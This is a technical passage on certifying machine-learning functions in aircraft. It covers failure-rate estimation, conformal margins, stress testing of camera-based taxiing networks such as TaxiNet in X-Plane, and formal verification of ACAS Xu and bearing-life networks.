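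In the published example, each condition combines the distance to the runway, up to four nautical miles, with the angle of the glide path, between 1 and 7 degrees. The algorithm picks a combination, runs the detector and records success or failure. It then fits a surrogate, a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts the chance of failure at untried combinations, and uses it to choose the next test. At the end, it averages the surrogate's predictions over all combinations, giving more weight to the common ones.

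After 33 iterations, the estimate was 5.8 × 10⁻³, 58 times the limit. Durand and colleagues stopped early to show what a developer could do about a failed requirement. One option is to improve the model. Another is to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where they say it would meet the limit.

With independent random tests, it would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁴. The algorithm needs far fewer tests because it assumes that failures occupy connected regions with reasonably smooth boundaries. That is plausible for failures caused by distance, since a small, distant runway is harder to see, but less plausible for a failure caused by one unusual runway marking, which could fall between the tested points. The example also leaves out weather and light, and each added variable makes the space harder to cover with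 tests. If the simulator's images are easier than real ones, the estimated failure rate will be too low. Durand and colleagues propose flying real tests at the points the algorithm chose, which would check both the simulator and the failure boundary.

The algorithm also treats distance as a random quantity, so it estimates the chance of failure at a randomly chosen point on an approach rather than over the whole approach. A real approach passes through every distance, so a detector that always fails between 3.0 and 3.1 nautical miles would fail on every approach, even though it would fail at few randomly chosen points. Whether this matters depends on how long the landing aid can do without a detection, which the calculation does not include.

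Conformal prediction attaches a margin to each output instead of estimating how often the model fails. Belkacem and colleagues list it among the methods that could supplement generalisation bounds. For a runway detector, engineers could take 99 labelled images that they did not use in training and measure how far the true runway extends beyond the predicted outline in each. They would then sort these distances and use the 95th smallest as a margin around every future outline. On a new image from the same conditions, the enlarged outline will contain the whole runway with a probability of at least 95%. This holds for any model, regardless of its size or internal structure.

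However, the guarantee is an average over all images. If nine images in ten are from daytime, a detector could cover the runway in 99% of daytime images and only 60% of dusk images and still reach 95% overall. Setting a margin that fails at most once in 100,000 images also requires at least 99,999 images. The method assumes that the new image and the earlier ones were equally likely to come in any order, which is not true of consecutive frames from one approach. A wider margin also makes the outline less useful to the landing aid.

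### Whether a frozen model has a failure rate

All of this assumes that a model has an error rate that engineers can estimate and use in a safety assessment. This is controversial in aviation because the usual process assigns failure probabilities to hardware but not to software. Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, reports that the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee had begun to argue about whether learned models have failure rates, and that opinion was split in the same way as over conventional software. EASA's draft guidance at the time accepted failure rates for models, which Pai thought contradicted EASA's position on software.

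The argument against using a failure rate is that a frozen model, unlike a bearing, does not wear out. It handles a given input the same way every time, whether correctly or not. On this view, a wrong output reveals a design error, which engineers should correct instead of calculating how often it will occur.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation to the FAA on the seventh draft of their standard, describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also calls the approach performance-based and equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of errors. These statements are compatible only if "correct" means meeting a requirement that permits some wrong outputs. The error rate is then part of the requirement instead of the safety assessment, and engineers still have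 to measure it.

A model that doesn't change can still have a failure rate because its inputs vary. If a runway detector always fails on wet concrete under a low sun, its chance of failing on the next approach is the chance of meeting those conditions. The failure rate therefore depends on where and when the aircraft lands as well as on the model. An airline that lands mostly at midday in a dry climate might meet those conditions once in 10,000 approaches, and one that lands at dusk on a rainy coast might meet them once in 50. The same model's failure rate would then be 200 times higher at the second airline.

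Dalla Corte treats the exceedance rate as an estimate of failure probability and lists the conditions this requires: complete and representative data, accurate labels, conditions that don't change over time, and a threshold at which an error really is a failure. Conventional software would need much the same conditions, so Pai is right that EASA's two positions are hard to reconcile in principle, but there is a practical reason to treat conventional software and learned models differently. Developers of conventional software aim to remove every error they find and can often locate the faulty line, whereas developers of learned models expect some errors to remain after training. A safety assessment that didn't assign a probability to those remaining errors would have to treat the model as either perfect or useless.

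An error rate seems justified on those terms, provided that engineers apply it only to the conditions in which they measured it. It does not justify treating the model like hardware elsewhere in the assessment. Engineers can multiply the failure probabilities of two identical computers, which seldom fail at the same time, but not those of two copies of a frozen model, which make the same errors on the same inputs.

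### Why testing alone cannot support very high confidence

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) states that if a system has run for n hours without a failure and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without one. To support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers would need about a billion hours of testing, or around 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, testing would still take more than a century.

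They add that even a target of 10⁻³ is demanding. The tests have to be a random sample of real operation, the test equipment has to reproduce the real surroundings, and every result has to be correctly judged a success or a failure. For a runway detector, that judgment depends on correct labels. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, engineers cannot confirm an error rate of 10⁻⁵ without checking every apparent error by hand, and even then they will miss cases where the model and the label are wrong in the same way.

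Aviation reaches 10⁻⁹ with conventional software because development assurance adds to the evidence from testing. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if this assurance makes engineers 95% confident beforehand that a system has no faults, n hours without a failure make it likely that another 10n hours will pass without one. If a small fleet flies 100,000 hours in its first year of service, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing could support that year. Experience from that year then supports the next, when more aircraft are flying.

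This reasoning is much weaker for a learned model, because the prior confidence comes from understanding how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby think that understanding is not currently feasible for machine learning. An engineer who expects a runway detector to be wrong on some approaches can hardly claim to be 95% confident that it has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend placing little trust in the model and surrounding it with simpler components that engineers can fully examine. In the table of landing approaches, this means moving from the row where nothing catches a wrong position to the row where other systems catch 99 in 100, which cuts the number of approaches from 300,000 to 3,000.

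Building up evidence in service is also harder when developers keep improving the model. When a developer corrects one line of conventional code, engineers can often show which functions the change affects and keep the evidence for the rest. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so the new version may fail on approaches that the old one handled correctly, and the old version's years without a failure are weak evidence about the new one.

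## Searching for failures with altered inputs and flight simulation

A test that estimates an error rate has to sample conditions about as often as they occur in service, so it can easily miss rare failures. Engineers have a better chance of finding such failures if they choose inputs that are likely to cause them.

Such a search can find a specific failure that engineers can trace to a cause and try to remove, but it cannot measure the failure rate. If they find a failure on their 50th attempt, that does not mean the detector fails on 2% of approaches, because they picked the attempts to make it fail. If they find no failures, they cannot use the 3/n rule to put an upper limit on the rate, because that rule assumes random samples.

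### Altering stored images

The simplest search reuses labelled images. Engineers darken each image, blur it, add sensor noise or draw rain on it, and then run the model again. They increase the change in steps and note when the error exceeds the acceptable limit. If the ODD allows three pixels of blur, a detector that exceeds the limit at two pixels fails the test, while one that stays within it up to six has some margin.

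Some changes to an image also change the correct answer. Shifting the image by ten pixels moves the runway, so the label has to move with it, while darkening the image leaves the label correct. Other changes reproduce only part of a real condition. Rain drawn over a photograph of a dry runway leaves out the wet surface and its reflections, so a detector that passes this test may still fail on a wet runway.

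Engineers need to compare the new output with both the old output and the label, because a detector that reports the same position for every image is stable but useless.

In its guidance, EASA asks developers to decide in advance how much change in the output is acceptable. They then check the stability of the learning algorithm, the stability of the trained model, and the model's robustness in adverse conditions. Task 3 of the MLEAP project looked for ways to do this. In its slides on the project, EASA (2024) lists empirical, statistical and formal methods as candidates, to be aligned with ISO/IEC 24029, an international standard on the robustness of neural networks. According to EASA, the project's interim findings had already contributed to Issue 02 of the guidance.

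Adverse conditions differ by application. They included background noise and French and Chinese accents for the project's speech transcriber, and poor lighting and blur for its damage detector. The collision-avoidance networks take numbers instead of images or sound, and their main requirement was to behave like the reference system across the full range of inputs. A developer therefore cannot apply an acceptable level from one application to another.

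Tests with altered images can also give false reassurance. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks from Stanford University that estimate an aeroplane's distance and angle from the runway centreline. Before a simulated image reaches the network, software shrinks it to 8 by 16 grey pixels and shifts all the pixel values equally so that their average is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If engineers tested the network by adding the same brightness to every pixel, the software would remove the change before it reached the network, and the network would pass perfectly.

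Real nightfall changes more than the average brightness. For a network trained only on afternoon images, the squared error rose from 3.3 in the afternoon to 68.9 at night. (This figure adds errors in distance and angle, so it isn't in metres.) A network trained on morning, afternoon, overcast and night images still did worst at night, even though a quarter of its training images showed night. Its error was 15.7 at night and between 2.7 and 3.7 in the other conditions.

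### Worst-case changes

Random noise is unlikely to be the noise that does the most damage. In a worst-case test, engineers set a limit, δ, on how much any pixel may change, and look for the change within that limit that moves the output furthest:

maximise |f(x + x̃) − f(x)|, where no pixel of x̃ is larger than δ

Here x is the original image, x̃ is the change and f is the model. For small networks, the tools that solve this problem can also prove that no change within the limit has more than a given effect.

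Worst-case changes to an input can cause much larger errors than random noise. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) compared the two on a simulated taxiing aeroplane that steered by camera. Worst-case changes of up to 3.5% of the brightness range could make the aeroplane leave the taxiway. When the researchers tried 5,000 random changes at every step and used the most harmful one, it never went more than 5 metres from the centreline. A developer who tested only with random noise would have concluded that the controller tolerated disturbances of this size.

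The exact worst-case pattern is unlikely to occur naturally, so a failure on it is not by itself evidence that the aircraft will fail in service. Such a failure matters more where someone might deliberately tamper with the image. Even when the concern is accidental failures, engineers can use the test to find which images are fragile and then look for what those images have in common.

### Synthetic scenes

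Engineers use a flight simulator to generate scenes with changes that filters cannot make to a photograph, such as moving the sun or adding a second runway. They know the simulated aeroplane's exact position, so they can derive the labels from it instead of marking images by hand. They can also make pairs of scenes that differ in one respect, such as whether the taxiway is wet, and attribute any difference in the machine-learning function's output to that change.

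A trained image generator can replace the simulator. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) uses one to check that a taxiing aeroplane stays on the runway and moves towards its centre. The generator makes the set of possible images easier to analyse. However, Chakraborty and Bansal object in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) that the failures found this way are only as accurate as the generated images.

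### Letting the output steer the aeroplane

In all these image tests, the model's output has no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the aeroplane according to the model's output and then draws the next image from the new position. Errors can add up or cancel out, and they can take the aeroplane to positions that the training images barely covered.

In the generator study, a network estimates the aeroplane's distance from the centreline, p, in metres and its angle from the centreline, θ, in degrees. The controller then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. Suppose the network always reads the angle 5° too high and makes no other error. The aeroplane will settle where it is parallel to the centreline and the steering angle is zero, so −0.74p − 0.44 × 5 = 0, and it will stay about 3 metres to one side (p ≈ −3). If the 5° error instead changed sign from one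 image to the next, most of it would cancel out, even though the average size of the error per image would be the same.

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing neural network for following a taxiway centreline. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) sorted 11,108 labelled images into five positions, from far left to far right, and three headings, then counted how often TaxiNet mistook one position or heading for another. It got the position right in 62% of images and the heading right in 70%. They used these error probabilities in a simplified model of the aeroplane and its controller to calculate the chance of leaving the taxiway within a given number of steps.

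Many of TaxiNet's errors are harmless in this model, because the controller gives the same command for "slightly left" as for "far left". Others are not. The published probabilities are enough to work out what happens in a single step near each edge:

| | Far left, heading left | Far right, heading right |
|---|---|---|
| Position correct | 25% | 36% |
| Heading correct | 96% | 52% |
| Leaves the taxiway in this step | 1.6% | 17% |
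| Turns beyond the 35° limit in this step | 0% | 2.6% |

When the aeroplane is on the left of the taxiway, it leaves the taxiway only if TaxiNet places it in the centre (38.2%) and reports a straight heading (4.3%), so the probability is 0.382 × 0.043, or 1.6%. When the aeroplane is on the right, TaxiNet estimates its position more accurately, but the aeroplane is about ten times as likely to leave the taxiway because TaxiNet so often reports the wrong heading. Neither overall accuracy figure shows this difference.

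These calculations treat errors in position and heading as independent, as Păsăreanu and colleagues do. Their model also draws a new error at each step, so it may understate the risk from glare and other causes of error that last for several images.

Chakraborty and Bansal used the X-Plane flight simulator to map the starting points from which a taxiing aeroplane would eventually run off the runway. They took 101 values each for the sideways position, the position along the runway and the heading, about a million combinations in all, and obtained the steering command for each. They repeated the calculation with perfect knowledge of the aeroplane's position. Some starting points were still unsafe, presumably because the aeroplane could not turn in time.

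The network's errors caused the additional unsafe points. Most lay near the runway's edges, with the aeroplane pointing away from the centre. From there the camera captures little of the runway, and the network's estimates are poor. A test set recorded during normal taxiing would contain few such images, but in a closed loop an earlier error can lead the aeroplane to these positions. The method does not extend easily to more variables, because adding the time of day in 101 steps would raise the number of combinations to about 104 million.

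### Adaptive stress testing

Most random closed-loop runs are uneventful. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm chooses the disturbances and tries to make the controller fail. Researchers had already applied it to aircraft collision avoidance before Julian and colleagues extended it to camera images. It works as follows:

1. Load a starting state, s₀, which includes the aeroplane's position and heading.
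2. Choose a disturbance, a, such as a change to the camera image.
3. Advance the simulator by one step. The model reads the disturbed image, the controller steers, and the aeroplane moves to a new state.
4. Give the algorithm a reward for that step.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the aeroplane fails or the run ends, then use the total reward to decide which disturbances to try in the next run.
6. Keep the runs that ended in failure and rank them by likelihood.

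The aim is to find the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a failure:

maximise p(a₀) × p(a₁) × … × p(aₜ₋₁), provided that sₜ is a failure

Here p(aᵢ) is the likelihood of the disturbance at step i. The algorithm uses logarithms so that it can add log-likelihoods instead of multiplying likelihoods. The reward for each ordinary step is log p(a), which is always negative in this experiment and is lower for less likely disturbances. The reward is 0 for reaching a failure and −α − β × (distance from failure) for ending a run without one, where α and β are large numbers. The algorithm therefore learns first to reach a failure, and only then to reach it by a more likely path.

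An image of 128 pixels has far too many possible disturbances to try at every step. Julian and colleagues therefore let the algorithm choose only the size of the disturbance and the direction in which to push the rudder command. A solver then found the pixel changes within that size that pushed the command furthest in that direction. They assumed that disturbance sizes follow a normal distribution, with small disturbances more likely than large ones. Their published scores correspond to a standard deviation of 1% of the brightness range.

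A disturbance of 4% is then four standard deviations and scores −½ × 4² − 0.92, or −8.92. One failure took 11 such steps, for a total of −98.1. Another took 26 steps at 2.8%, each scoring −4.84, for a total of −125.8. The shorter sequence of stronger disturbances therefore ranks as more likely.

That ranking assumes that the disturbances at each step are independent. If a single smear on the lens caused the disturbance throughout the run, it would be fairer to count its likelihood only once. The scores would then be −8.92 and −4.84, and the long, weak sequence would rank first. Many camera disturbances last longer than a second, so engineers should use the ranking to decide which failures to examine first, not to estimate how often each will occur.

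### Failures of camera-based taxiing

Julian and colleagues simulated a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing at 5 metres per second along a runway at Grant County International Airport in Washington State. The X-Plane simulator supplied one image per second from a camera on the right wing. The network had only 32 ReLU neurons and took the same 8-by-16-pixel input that Paul and colleagues describe. A run counted as a failure if the aeroplane went more than 10 metres from the centreline within the first 200 metres.

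Under ordinary conditions the controller did well. In 400 runs with different starting positions, headings, cloud conditions and times of day, the aeroplane was never much more than a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. Adaptive stress testing gave a different picture:

| Largest pixel change | Disturbances to choose from | Steps to failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2 | None found | – |
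| 2.7% | 2 | None found | – |
| 2.8% | 2 | 26 | −125.8 |
| 3.5% | 2 | 21 | −147.9 |
| 3.5% | 6 | 46 | −249.5 |
| 4.0% | 2 | 11 | −98.1 |

At 4%, constant pressure to the left was enough to push the aeroplane off the taxiway. At 3.5% it was not, but the algorithm found that turning the aeroplane slightly right, then sharply left, still forced it off. A test that applied the same disturbance throughout would have missed this failure.

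The two rows for 3.5% also show that the algorithm can miss a more likely failure. The six disturbances included both of those available in the two-disturbance search, so the algorithm could have found the same 21-step failure, but it returned a much less likely one. It may also have missed a failure at 2.7%, where the result was "No failure found".

In the images from the 21-step run, Julian and colleagues noticed that the aeroplane crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes, where the network was unusually easy to mislead. To check this, they replayed the disturbances from different starting points along the runway. The aeroplane reached the edge when it crossed between dashes and stayed on the taxiway otherwise. They did not retrain the network.

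Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested Boeing's TaxiNet in the X-Plane flight simulator and retrained it, as described in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. They varied the time of day, clouds, rain and the aeroplane's starting position rather than individual pixels. Boeing required the aeroplane to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Because some runs began as far as 8 metres away, the aeroplane had ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres and then had to stay there until the 30-second run ended.

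For each run, the software calculated a margin as well as a pass or fail. In the simpler case where the aeroplane starts near the centreline, the margin is 1.5 metres minus the largest deviation, so a run that strays 1.2 metres passes by 0.3 metres and one that strays 2.5 metres fails by 1 metre. A search can use the margin to move towards a failure before finding one.

TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55% of about 4,000 random runs, and in 9% the aeroplane left the runway. These figures don't show how often TaxiNet would fail in service, because few aeroplanes begin taxiing 8 metres off the centreline at an angle of 30°. When Fremont and colleagues gave the controller the true position instead of TaxiNet's estimate, the controller met the requirement in the runs that had failed, so the network had caused those failures.

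Fremont and colleagues found several causes by plotting the margins against each condition. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses and the painted markings disappear. More surprisingly, it did badly on clear afternoons, when the images were bright and sharp but the aeroplane's own shadow was moving across them. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the large swings in afternoon performance disappeared.

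They then trained new networks on new sets of simulated images, each the same size as the original training set:

| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| New images, conditions chosen at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| New images, conditions spread evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| New images, concentrated on the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

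The new images removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. The network in the last row also did better at the intersection, though the aeroplane still typically strayed several metres there. That network did worse than the other two new networks on the rest of the runway.

Adding failures to an existing training set worked less well. Fremont and colleagues took the 82% network and continued its training with 20% more images. With more general images, it reached 85%. With images from the conditions where it failed most, it stayed at 82%, and with images of the intersection alone, it fell to 73%. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so chance may explain part of the differences. Still, the drop to 73% is a good reason to repeat the whole search on each new network instead of retesting only the cases that failed before.

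These networks are now outdated as products. Fremont and colleagues called TaxiNet a simple prototype that was not meant for deployment, and the weakness at the gaps between dashes was specific to one very small network from 2020. The research setting has changed less. The runway-alignment study that Paul and colleagues published in July 2026 still uses simulated images of the same runway and a network of almost the same design, although it assumes a level A function.

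### From the simulator to the airfield

The main objection to these methods is that a simulator may produce failures that do not occur in reality and miss others that do. How serious this is depends on the failure. The runway intersection is on the airport map, so engineers can photograph it from a real aeroplane and run the network on the pictures. Real aeroplanes also cast shadows, but a real shadow may be softer or darker than X-Plane's. Pixel changes calculated by a solver are the hardest to connect with anything on an airfield.

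Missed failures are harder to deal with. Fremont and colleagues noticed that X-Plane seemed to draw no rain below a setting of about 25%, so their tests left out light rain. They also drew a tyre mark on the runway and dropped it from the search after seeing almost no effect, but one drawn mark is weak evidence about the effect of a real touchdown zone covered in rubber. Julian and colleagues left skid marks and reflective puddles for future work.

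The objection also applies to retraining. Fremont and colleagues measured the improvement from 55% to 86% in the same simulator that supplied the new training images. Some of that improvement may come from fitting X-Plane better, as with the runway detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained only on X-Plane images. That detector performed poorly on other images, but those were also synthetic, so the results do not show how large the difference between X-Plane and a real camera is.

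*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA final report published in June, reviews current verification methods and newer ones for learned functions. It finds that engineers need better ways to manage the uncertainties in these models and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. It also covers in-flight protection through run-time assurance and plans for handling failures, which would help with failures that no search has found. The work ran from September 2021 to September 2024, so the report is not a guide to later experiments.

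Julian and colleagues suggested using a real aeroplane on a taxiway to check the simulator. The check needs two comparisons. Engineers can recreate a sample of the simulated failures on an airfield, with the same position, heading and light, to learn how many occur on a real aeroplane. They also have to recreate failures from recorded taxi runs in the simulator to learn how many real failures it misses.

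Suppose 30 of 50 simulated failures also occur on the airfield, but only 12 of 40 real failures occur in the simulator. The simulator would be useful for finding failures, since most of those it produced would be worth fixing. But 28 of the 40 real failures would not occur in it, so a search that found nothing would be poor evidence that the function was safe.

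## Proving properties of a neural network

Even a well-designed search can miss a failure. Engineers can use formal verification to prove that a particular failure is impossible for every input in a chosen set, including inputs nobody has tested. This works best for small networks that take a few numbers as input, such as those for collision avoidance, and is much harder for networks that take camera images.

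### Stating the question

Engineers choose a set of inputs, X, and a set of acceptable outputs, Y. They then try to establish that the network, f, has this property:

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

A program called a solver searches for a counterexample, meaning an input in X whose output lies outside Y. If it finds one, engineers can run that input through the network and see the failure. If it proves that none exists, the property holds throughout X, even when X contains too many inputs to test one by one.

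Trying to prove a property can reveal failures that tests miss, as the earlier brake-warning network shows. The network computes h₁ = ReLU(L + R) and h₂ = ReLU(L − R + 1) from the left and right brake temperatures, and it warns if h₁ − h₂ is above zero. Suppose engineers want to prove that it always warns when L is at least 0.6. X is then the set of temperature pairs with L from 0.6 to 1 and R from 0 to 1, and Y is the set of outputs above zero. A solver would return a counterexample such as L = 0.9 and R = 0.1, where the output is −0.8. Three tests missed this failure even though they achieved full branch coverage.

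### Why a loose bound can fail

The same network does always warn when the right brake is hot. Its output equals 2R − 1, so if R is at least 0.6, the output is at least 0.2. A solver does not start with that formula, though. The cheapest way to look for a proof is to carry the smallest and largest possible values through the network one step at a time:

| Quantity | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
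| L | 0 | 1 |
| R | 0.6 | 1 |
| h₁ = ReLU(L + R) | 0.6 | 2 |
| h₂ = ReLU(L − R + 1) | 0 | 1.4 |
| h₁ − h₂ | −0.8 | 2 |

The lower bound on the output is −0.8, which is below zero, so this calculation cannot rule out a missing warning. It does not show a failure either, because no temperatures in the set produce that output. The calculation combined the smallest h₁, which occurs only when the left brake is at 0, with the largest h₂, which occurs only when the left brake is at 1. Checking a property with interval bounds never misses a real failure, but it can fail to prove a property that is true.

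Engineers can tighten the bounds by dividing the input set into pieces. If they divide the range of L into six equal parts and repeat the calculation for each, the lower bound on the output in every part is 0.2 − 1/6, or about 0.03, which proves the property. Five parts would give a bound of exactly zero, which is not enough. However, dividing each of ten inputs into six parts would produce about 60 million boxes.

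A solver can also keep the formulas instead of just the ranges. Here neither sum falls below zero, so both ReLUs pass their sums on unchanged and L cancels out, leaving 2R − 1.

### Splitting into cases

That shortcut fails when a neuron's sum is positive for some inputs in X and negative for others. The solver then has to consider an active case, in which the ReLU passes the sum on, and an inactive case, in which it outputs zero. The neuron is linear in each case, which makes it easy to analyse.

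*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a small network with one input, x, and two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), whose outputs are added. (The paper describes the network's output as always identical to its input, but its equations give |x|, which equals x only when x is not negative.) Suppose that x ranges from −1 to 1 and engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Interval bounds allow each neuron to reach 1, so they give a maximum of 2 and the proof fails. The solver can complete the proof by splitting only on the first neuron, because this also settles the second. If the first neuron is active, x is at least zero, so the second is inactive and the output is x, which is at most 1. If the first neuron is inactive, the output is −x, which is also at most 1.

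In the worst case, each split settles only one neuron, so a network with n undecided neurons has 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. Practical solvers therefore alternate between bounding and splitting. They compute bounds, settle as many neurons as the bounds allow, split on one of the rest, and compute tighter bounds for each case. Once the bounds prove the property in one case, the solver doesn't need to split that case further.

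Reluplex postpones splitting for as long as possible. It builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities, and gives each neuron two variables, one for the sum going in and one for the value coming out. The two may disagree for a while. To find out whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 0.5 in the small network, Reluplex starts with every variable at zero and works as follows:

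1. It raises the network's output to 0.5.
2. To balance the equations, it sets the first neuron's output to 0.5, which no longer matches that neuron's sum of 0.
3. It raises the sum to 0.5, and then has to set x to 0.5 as well.
4. The second neuron's sum becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0, which is consistent, so x = 0.5 is an answer.

This example needed no split. On larger networks, Reluplex splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times.

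### The ACAS Xu study of 2017

Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. Its 45 neural networks need less than 3 megabytes of memory and replaced a lookup table that needed more than 2 gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and takes as input the distance to the intruder aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the one with the lowest score. Developers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests cannot rule out a wrong answer in a situation they did not cover.

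The study covered ten properties, some of them on many networks:

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In a similar situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 hours |
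| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Both hold for all | 11 hours |
| With an intruder near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Holds | 5 hours |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Fails | 11 hours |
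| Advice is consistent within a given region (three other properties) | 1 each | All hold | 83 hours |

In the "weak left" failure in the table, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. They judged the other 35 failures acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. That may be a good reason, but a developer who drops a property after it fails should expect a regulator to examine the explanation closely.

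Katz and colleagues also checked whether small changes to an input could change the advice. At one of the five inputs they examined, changing each input value by up to 0.025 could not alter the advice, but some change of up to 0.05 could. Larger ranges of change took much longer to check. At another input, the proof took six seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1. Proving that small changes cannot alter the advice at any input requires comparing two copies of the network, which doubles the number of neurons, and Reluplex could do this only for small networks.

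None of these properties directly concerns whether the aircraft avoid each other. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues came closer by working out the region in which each piece of advice is safe and using Reluplex to check whether a network ever gives that advice outside its region. But an encounter involves many decisions in a row, and Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, name the cumulative effect of these decisions as one of the main difficulties. Other researchers analysed whole encounters with the ACAS Xu networks and found some that ended in a collision.

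### Keeping part of the table

Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, considered the ten properties insufficient for certification because nothing explicitly linked them to the collision-avoidance standard. They instead used the lookup table as the requirement because it is part of that standard, and they kept the parts of the table that the networks failed to reproduce.

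The method divides the possible encounters into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries in the table. The property requires any advice the network can give within a box to match the table's advice at one of the corners. DeepPoly, a fast tool, first computed bounds for every box in about 15 minutes and proved many of the boxes correct. Reluplex and a similar solver, Planet, then worked on the undecided boxes for 48 to 63 hours, depending on the networks. Wherever the property fails, the design stores the box and the matching piece of the table. In flight, a conventional check determines whether the current encounter lies in a stored box, and if so the system uses the table instead of the network.

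The published storage sizes, at 24 bytes per box, imply about 40,000 failed boxes out of 304,000 for the 2017 networks, but only about 170 for each of two new sets of networks. Damour and colleagues trained the new networks on the whole table and encouraged overfitting, which is normally a mistake, because the table contains all the right answers and the goal is to memorize it. According to Pagetti (2023), using networks reduces memory use from 4 gigabytes to 3 megabytes, so a few kilobytes of stored boxes barely reduce that saving.

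The published proof covers only part of the operational design domain (ODD). Damour and colleagues fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second, which they argue is usually the worst case, and considered only encounters without vertical separation. The full space has about 36.8 billion boxes, 121,000 times as many as the proof covered. The slower solvers would need more than 600 years to check them on the same equipment, but many computers could share the work because the boxes are independent.

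The comparison is also less strict where the table's advice changes. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives the same advice at every corner. In the others, the network may give the advice from any corner anywhere in the box. A network that matches the table perfectly will also repeat any poor advice the table contains. Damour and colleagues therefore added simulated encounters to compare how the two designs behave in operation.

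*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network with a solver called Marabou. The analysis found that the network always turns away from the intruder when both aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, but fails to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues used another solver, Venus, on two Boeing systems to find the conditions in which the systems operate safely, or counterexamples where they do not.

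### Predicting when a bearing will wear out

EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a different kind of network in their joint project ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), whose report came out in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so there is time to catch an error before it affects a flight.

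Nobody can write down the correct remaining life for every possible set of readings, but engineers can say how the estimate should behave:

- **Stability:** a small change in the readings should cause only a small change in the estimate. An engineer might require, for example, that a 1% change in any reading moves the estimate by no more than ten hours.
- **Robustness:** the estimate should remain acceptable for inputs near the limits of the ODD, which is how Cofer uses the term.
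- **Monotonicity:** if an indicator of wear gets steadily worse over the period that the network examines, the estimated life should not go up.

A network can satisfy all three properties and still be wrong. For example, one that always predicts 500 hours is stable and never raises its estimate as wear increases. Proving these properties therefore supplements accuracy tests but cannot replace them.

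Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) checked such properties in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*. The estimator is a deep convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across its whole input. Proving a property for every possible input was impractical, so they proved it in a small region around each point in the test data. They combined abstract interpretation, which computes bounds much like those in the brake example, with simulation to search for counterexamples.

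Small regions cover very little of a large input space. If a network takes ten readings and each region extends 1% of the range on either side of a test point, one region covers 0.02¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷, of the space, and a million of them cover at most 10⁻¹¹. Most of the space consists of combinations of readings that no bearing would produce, so the gap matters less than the fraction suggests, but proving the property around every test point still does not prove it for every bearing. Kirov and colleagues did not calculate how closely the local results approximate the global property and left that to future work.

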